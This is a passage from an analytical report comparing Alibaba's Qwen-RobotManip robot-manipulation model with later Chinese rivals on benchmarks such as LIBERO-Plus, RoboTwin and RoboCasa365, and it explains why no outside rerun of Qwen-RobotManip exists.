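| Physical Intelligence | π0.7 | π0, π0.5 | None for π0.7; RoboChallenge generalist track for π0.5 | 45 | 17.67 |
| Nvidia | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.5, N1.6 and N1.7; Cosmos-Policy | RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, Hard, for GR00T N1.7 | 69.4 | 20.7 |

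## Chinese laboratories' results and later tests of Qwen-RobotManip

No independent rerun of Qwen-RobotManip was known as of early December 2026. Later papers that compare their models with it copy Alibaba's own scores. By those scores, at least four models that were not in Alibaba's tables beat it on RoboCasa365, led by Xiaomi-Robotics-1 with 57.4% against Qwen's 35.9%. On LIBERO-Plus, RoboTwin-Clean2Rand and EBench, no later model is known to have beaten the better of Qwen's two versions.

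### The Chinese models in Alibaba's tables

Alibaba compared Qwen-RobotManip with five other Chinese models for handling objects, one of which, ABot-M0, is also Alibaba's. *ABot-M0* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists an alibaba-inc.com address for correspondence, and the ABot series comes from Amap.

*ManipScope* (2026), an outside test of robot models, lists Dexmal's Hugging Face account as the source of DM0.5, the successor to DM0. So DM0 almost certainly comes from Dexmal too, which also built RoboChallenge.

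Most of the sizes in the table come from *REKI* (Marrie, Pacaud and colleagues, 2026), which presents a small open VLA from the French laboratories Kyutai and Inria.

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Example of its results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM0 | Dexmal | 1.7 billion in the language model alone | 37% on RoboChallenge's generalist track |
| Being-H0.7 | BeingBeyond, a startup | 3 billion | 99.2% on LIBERO |
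| ABot-M0 | Amap (Alibaba) | 4.6 billion | 58.3% on 24 simulated humanoid tasks |
| X-VLA | Tsinghua University and others | 0.9 billion | 50.0% on EBench's pick-and-place tasks |
| InternVLA-A1 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2.7 billion in version A1.5 | 93.3% on RoboTwin Easy (version A1.5) |

DM0 can either act at once or write out its reasoning and then act on it (*DM0*, 2026). Dexmal designed it to learn from web, driving and robot data together. *InternVLA-A1* (2026) describes a model with three parts: one interprets the scene, one predicts what it will look like next, and one uses both to choose the movement.

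Being-H0.7 also predicts the future, but as a compact internal summary rather than a picture. Its developers pretrained it on a large collection of first-person videos. *Being-H0.7* (2026) reports results on 12 tasks with three real robots, including catching a fast rolling ball, pouring into a moving container and sorting parcels on a conveyor. The model led in all five groups of tasks. Alibaba has published no Qwen-RobotManip results on moving targets like these.

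Several rivals also build on Alibaba's Qwen models. DM0 uses Qwen3-1.7B as its language model, and InternVLA-A1.5 uses Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller relative of Qwen-RobotManip's backbone. A Qwen backbone therefore can't fully explain Qwen-RobotManip's lead over DM0.

### LingBot-VLA, Xiaomi and Tencent

The most notable omission from Alibaba's tables is LingBot-VLA, which Robbyant released in January 2026. Robbyant is another rival with ties to Alibaba, which owns a large minority stake in Robbyant's parent, the payments company Ant Group. LingBot-VLA's developers trained it on about 20,000 hours of real data from nine types of two-armed robot.

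Robbyant then tested it on a much larger scale than Alibaba did in its own laboratory. According to *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), each of four robot platforms did 100 tasks, with 130 demonstrations per task for fine-tuning, or 52,000 in total if every platform had its own demonstrations. Alibaba's largest comparison with rivals on its own robots covered 11 tasks. Robbyant reports a clear lead over its competitors, but like Alibaba, it ran the test itself.

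Robbyant also published its code, base model and benchmark data, so Alibaba could have included LingBot-VLA in June. A second version followed in July. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) describes 60,000 hours of pretraining data, three times as much as for the first version, including 10,000 hours of first-person videos of people. Robbyant tested the second version on the GM-100 benchmark, for which Alibaba has published no Qwen score.

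Xiaomi-Robotics-1 also appeared in July, too late to be included in Alibaba's tables. Xiaomi pretrained it on more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people using handheld grippers fitted with cameras, which capture real gripper movements without a robot. Xiaomi then trained the model on about 10,000 more hours of data, mostly from real robots, to adapt it to robot arms and ordinary instructions.

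The scaling experiment in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) is more convincing than Alibaba's in one respect, because the final test used real robots in rooms that were not in the training data. The robots put away shoes, packed bags, and tidied tables and sofas. The training data included these tasks, but not the particular objects.

| Handheld-gripper data used in pretraining | Success rate |
|---|---|
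| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

Increasing the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours still added six points. Larger models also succeeded more often. With all 20,000 hours, the success rate was 61% for the smallest model, 75% for the middle one and 79% for the largest, which has 10.5 billion parameters.

Xiaomi also fine-tuned its model and π0.5 on four new tasks: packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box. With 36 hours of demonstrations in total, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 30 of 40 trials and π0.5 in 16 (95% Wilson intervals of 60% to 86% and 26% to 55%), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But nine hours of data per task is much more than the 20 to 50 demonstrations per task in Alibaba's ARX trials, so the result doesn't show which company's model learns faster from a few examples.

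RoboDojo, a benchmark with more than 42 simulated tasks, offers a comparison with Tencent. Xiaomi reports these results, with a process score out of 100 and then a success rate:

| Model | Precision tasks | Memory tasks | Average of all five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 26.69 / 18.83% | 7.81 / 6.56% | 20.07 / 13.93% |
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA (Tencent) | 13.81 / 8.00% | 13.37 / 12.11% | 13.07 / 8.80% |
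| π0.5 | 12.40 / 5.50% | 5.78 / 4.56% | 11.41 / 6.91% |
| X-VLA | 18.32 / 12.00% | 4.76 / 3.56% | 10.13 / 6.52% |

Tencent's model won on the memory tasks because it keeps track of past observations, which Xiaomi's did not do in this test. X-VLA came second on precision despite being much smaller than π0.5. All the success rates are low, so RoboDojo leaves far more room for improvement than LIBERO does. Alibaba has published no Qwen score on it. (ByteDance, which makes the GR series of robot models, appears in neither Xiaomi's comparisons nor those of Marrie and colleagues.)

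### Qwen-VLA, Alibaba's other robot model

Alibaba's Qwen team published a report on another VLA, Qwen-VLA, on 28 May 2026, 19 days before it launched the Qwen-Robot suite. Qwen-VLA uses the same Qwen3.5-4B backbone as Qwen-RobotManip, but it both handles objects and navigates.

The two models share three handling tests. The table gives success rates in per cent, from *Qwen-VLA* (2026) and the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*.

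| Test | Qwen-VLA | Qwen-RobotManip, Base | Qwen-RobotManip, Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.9 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| RoboTwin Easy | 86.1 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| RoboTwin Hard | 87.2 | 92.5 | 94.0 |

Qwen-RobotManip scores higher than Qwen-VLA on all three benchmarks, but the comparison favors it because Alibaba fine-tuned a separate copy for each benchmark, while using a single copy of Qwen-VLA for every handling and navigation test. Using one copy for everything probably accounts for some of Qwen-VLA's gap on RoboTwin.

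Qwen-VLA is further behind in navigation. *[Paper Notes] Qwen-VLA*, a reader's summary of the report, lists success rates of 57.5% on R2R and 59.6% on RxR. Qwen-RobotNav's 4B version scored 66.9% and 71.3% with a single camera. Alibaba's summary of its Qwen-VLA report gives 69.0% for R2R, but that is an "oracle" success rate, which also counts runs where the robot passed the goal without stopping there.

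Both models also ran on real ALOHA robots. Qwen-VLA succeeded in 83.6% of familiar trials and 76.9% of changed ones, compared with 88.6% and 87.5% for Qwen-RobotManip. The tasks may have differed, so these figures don't show which model is better. Without pretraining, Qwen-VLA's design succeeded in only 48.5% of familiar trials and 36.2% of changed ones.

Alibaba says it built Qwen-VLA to test whether one model could learn many kinds of physical task together, and Qwen-RobotManip to test whether manipulation data from different robots becomes more useful once it has a consistent form. These separate aims may explain why two such similar models appeared nineteen days apart. That is too short a time to develop one from the other, so the projects almost certainly ran in parallel.

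They also handled mismatched robot data in opposite ways. Qwen-RobotManip converts gripper movements into the camera's point of view. Qwen-VLA leaves each dataset's movements in their original format and describes the robot and its controls in a written prompt. It also has an unusual first training stage in which the action module learns from text alone. According to the reader's summary, this stage raised success on one simulated single-arm test from 60.9% to 71.1%.

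Qwen-RobotManip's better scores may not be due to conversion, because the models also differed in training data, action modules and fine-tuning. The shared tests also don't include moving to a new robot, where conversion should help most.

### Which models have passed Qwen-RobotManip?

The table compares Qwen's scores with those of the strongest later rival on each test. All figures are success rates in per cent, and each developer reported its own.

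| Benchmark | Qwen, Base | Qwen, Context | Later rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | 89.0 | 91.4 | REKI, 90.4 |
| RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, Hard | 62.6 | 69.4 | REKI, 48.7 |
| RoboCasa365, total | 35.9 | 33.8 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 57.4 |
| EBench | 45.6 | 43.6 | MM-ABC, 44.7 |

Marrie and colleagues write that REKI scores highest on LIBERO-Plus, but they compare it only with Qwen's Base version. The Context version scores one point higher than REKI. Since Alibaba's two results for the Base version differ by 1.1 points, REKI and Qwen are practically equal.

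On EBench, *MM-ABC* (2026) reports a success rate of 44.71% and a process score of 59, compared with 45.6% and 60 for Qwen's Base version. With 794 test cases, the standard error of the difference in success rate is about 2.5 points, so the two models are level here as well.

Only on RoboCasa365 has Qwen clearly lost its lead:

| Model | Total | Atomic | Composite-seen | Composite-unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
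| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 57.4 | 80.2 | 57.1 | 32.1 |
| ABot-M0.6 | 46.6 | 79.4 | 48.3 | 7.9 |
| ABot-M0.5 | 40.4 | 75.9 | 38.3 | 2.7 |
| REKI | 38.4 | 65.8 | 32.0 | 14.1 |
| Qwen-RobotManip, Base | 35.9 | 68.6 | 20.1 | 14.9 |

Two of the four models above Qwen belong to Alibaba's own ABot series. Their higher totals come from tasks in the training data. On composite-unseen tasks, which require combining skills in new ways, both ABot models score well below Qwen, and REKI is about level with it. Only Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is far ahead, with more than twice Qwen's score. Qwen's score on these tasks was the best part of its RoboCasa365 result in June, and it still compares better with rivals' scores than its total does.

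Xiaomi's score also has some outside support. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) tested several models on the 20 composite tasks in which the robot must drive around. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 44% of the trials used to develop the researchers' own system and 45% of a held-out set with new starting scenes, close to its published average of 44.6% over all 32 composite tasks. The next-best VLA in the same tests, RLDX-1, scored 15% and 14%.

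The researchers' own system scored 49% on the held-out set, slightly better than Xiaomi's model. The system uses Kimi K3, a general-purpose Chinese AI model, to direct the robot and deal with failures. An earlier system with the same AI model had scored 18%, so the design of the software around a model can evidently matter as much as the choice of VLA.

### REKI as a partial replication

REKI comes closest to an outside check on Qwen-RobotManip's design. Marrie and colleagues copied the layout of its action module, slowed down human videos as Alibaba had done, and used many of the same public datasets. But they used the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 as the backbone instead of the 4-billion one, left out the videos with robot arms drawn in, and kept each robot dataset's original control format.

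REKI still came within a point of Qwen's best LIBERO-Plus score. That makes Alibaba's result easier to believe, but it weakens the case that good results require a consistent movement format. LIBERO-Plus uses only one type of robot, so this evidence doesn't apply to transfer between robots.

Some of the REKI results also conflict with Alibaba's explanation of its LIBERO-Plus scores. The table compares each model with a version that had no robot pretraining.

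| Test | Qwen, no pretraining | Qwen, Base | REKI, no pretraining | REKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, camera moved | 70.4 | 87.2 | 94.4 | 93.2 |
| LIBERO-Plus, different starting pose | 44.9 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 75.6 |
| LIBERO-Plus, total | 78.3 | 89.0 | 86.1 | 90.4 |
| RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, Hard | 22.6 | 62.6 | 26.3 | 48.7 |

Alibaba attributes Qwen's robustness to moved cameras to pretraining on varied robots. REKI, which had no robot pretraining, did better on the moved-camera test. Much of its success came from fine-tuning, during which Marrie and colleagues randomly changed colours, cropped images and hid some of the cameras. REKI's score with a moved camera fell by 23.6 points without the colour changes and cropping, and by 21.5 points without the hidden cameras.

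Hiding cameras may work because LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera. A robot that has learned to rely on its wrist camera is largely unaffected by the change. A high score on this part of the benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a model can interpret images from unfamiliar viewpoints.

The other results fit Alibaba's account better. Pretraining helped both models with unfamiliar starting poses and in RoboTwin's messy scenes, where Qwen gained 40.0 points and REKI 22.4. Qwen's bigger backbone, additional data or movement format could each explain the difference, and no experiment has separated their effects. Qwen's lead on RoboTwin-Clean2Rand remains its strongest result on the shared simulated tests, and also the one that most needs an outside rerun.

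REKI also supports the idea behind Qwen's Context version, that a robot benefits from remembering its recent past. REKI's memory covers the current moment and two earlier ones, and adds less than 1% to prediction time. This memory raised the RoboCasa365 total from 33.0% to 38.4%, whereas Qwen's Context version scored 2.1 points below the Base version on that test.

Marrie and colleagues found that memory helps partly by making REKI less likely to move an arm back and forth between two poses. On RoboTwin's plain scenes, a version trained without memory did this in 18.6% of trials, and fewer than 5% of those trials succeeded. With memory, REKI did it in 4.1% of trials.

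### Why nobody has rerun Qwen-RobotManip

The main obstacle to outside testing is access to the models. In October, Marrie and colleagues listed both Qwen-RobotManip and Qwen-VLA among the models without public weights, and they took their Qwen scores from Alibaba's report. Xiaomi's RoboCasa365 figures for Qwen are identical to Alibaba's. *ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026) includes the Qwen-Robot suite only in a table of capabilities. RoboChallenge remains the only known outside test of Qwen-RobotManip.

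Outside tests of other models show that rerunning a benchmark can reveal what the published scores depend on. *ManipScope* evaluated twelve released checkpoints, which are saved copies of trained models. One of them, apparently X-VLA's, had published RoboTwin success rates of 79% for arranging coloured blocks in order and 22% for stacking three blocks. With RoboTwin's ordinary written instructions, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials on the first task and none of 30 on the second. With only the bare name of the task, which is what the developers' own test code uses, it succeeded in 28 of 30 and 16 of 30. The published scores were real, but they depended on a form of instruction that no ordinary user would type.

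Reruns can also show that models score too closely to rank reliably. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran six models, including Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and UnifoLM-VLA-0 (from the Chinese robot maker Unitree), three times each on LIBERO. Their averages ranged from 96.5% to 98.1%, and several of the gaps between models were smaller than the variation between runs of the same model.

Scores for a single model can vary far more on harder tests. Alibaba lists π0 at 53.6% on LIBERO-Plus, while Marrie and colleagues cite 69.4% from another paper. Alibaba's two reports give 50.4% and 85.7% for versions of StarVLA on RoboTwin Easy, a gap probably due in large part to different fine-tuning data.

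The amount of fine-tuning varies just as widely. Marrie and colleagues collected the published figures for LIBERO: π0 was fine-tuned on about 1 million examples and RLDX-1 on 15.4 million, counting repeats. Alibaba gives no such figure for the Qwen-RobotManip runs in these comparisons, so even a laboratory that obtained the pretrained weights would have to guess how long to fine-tune them.
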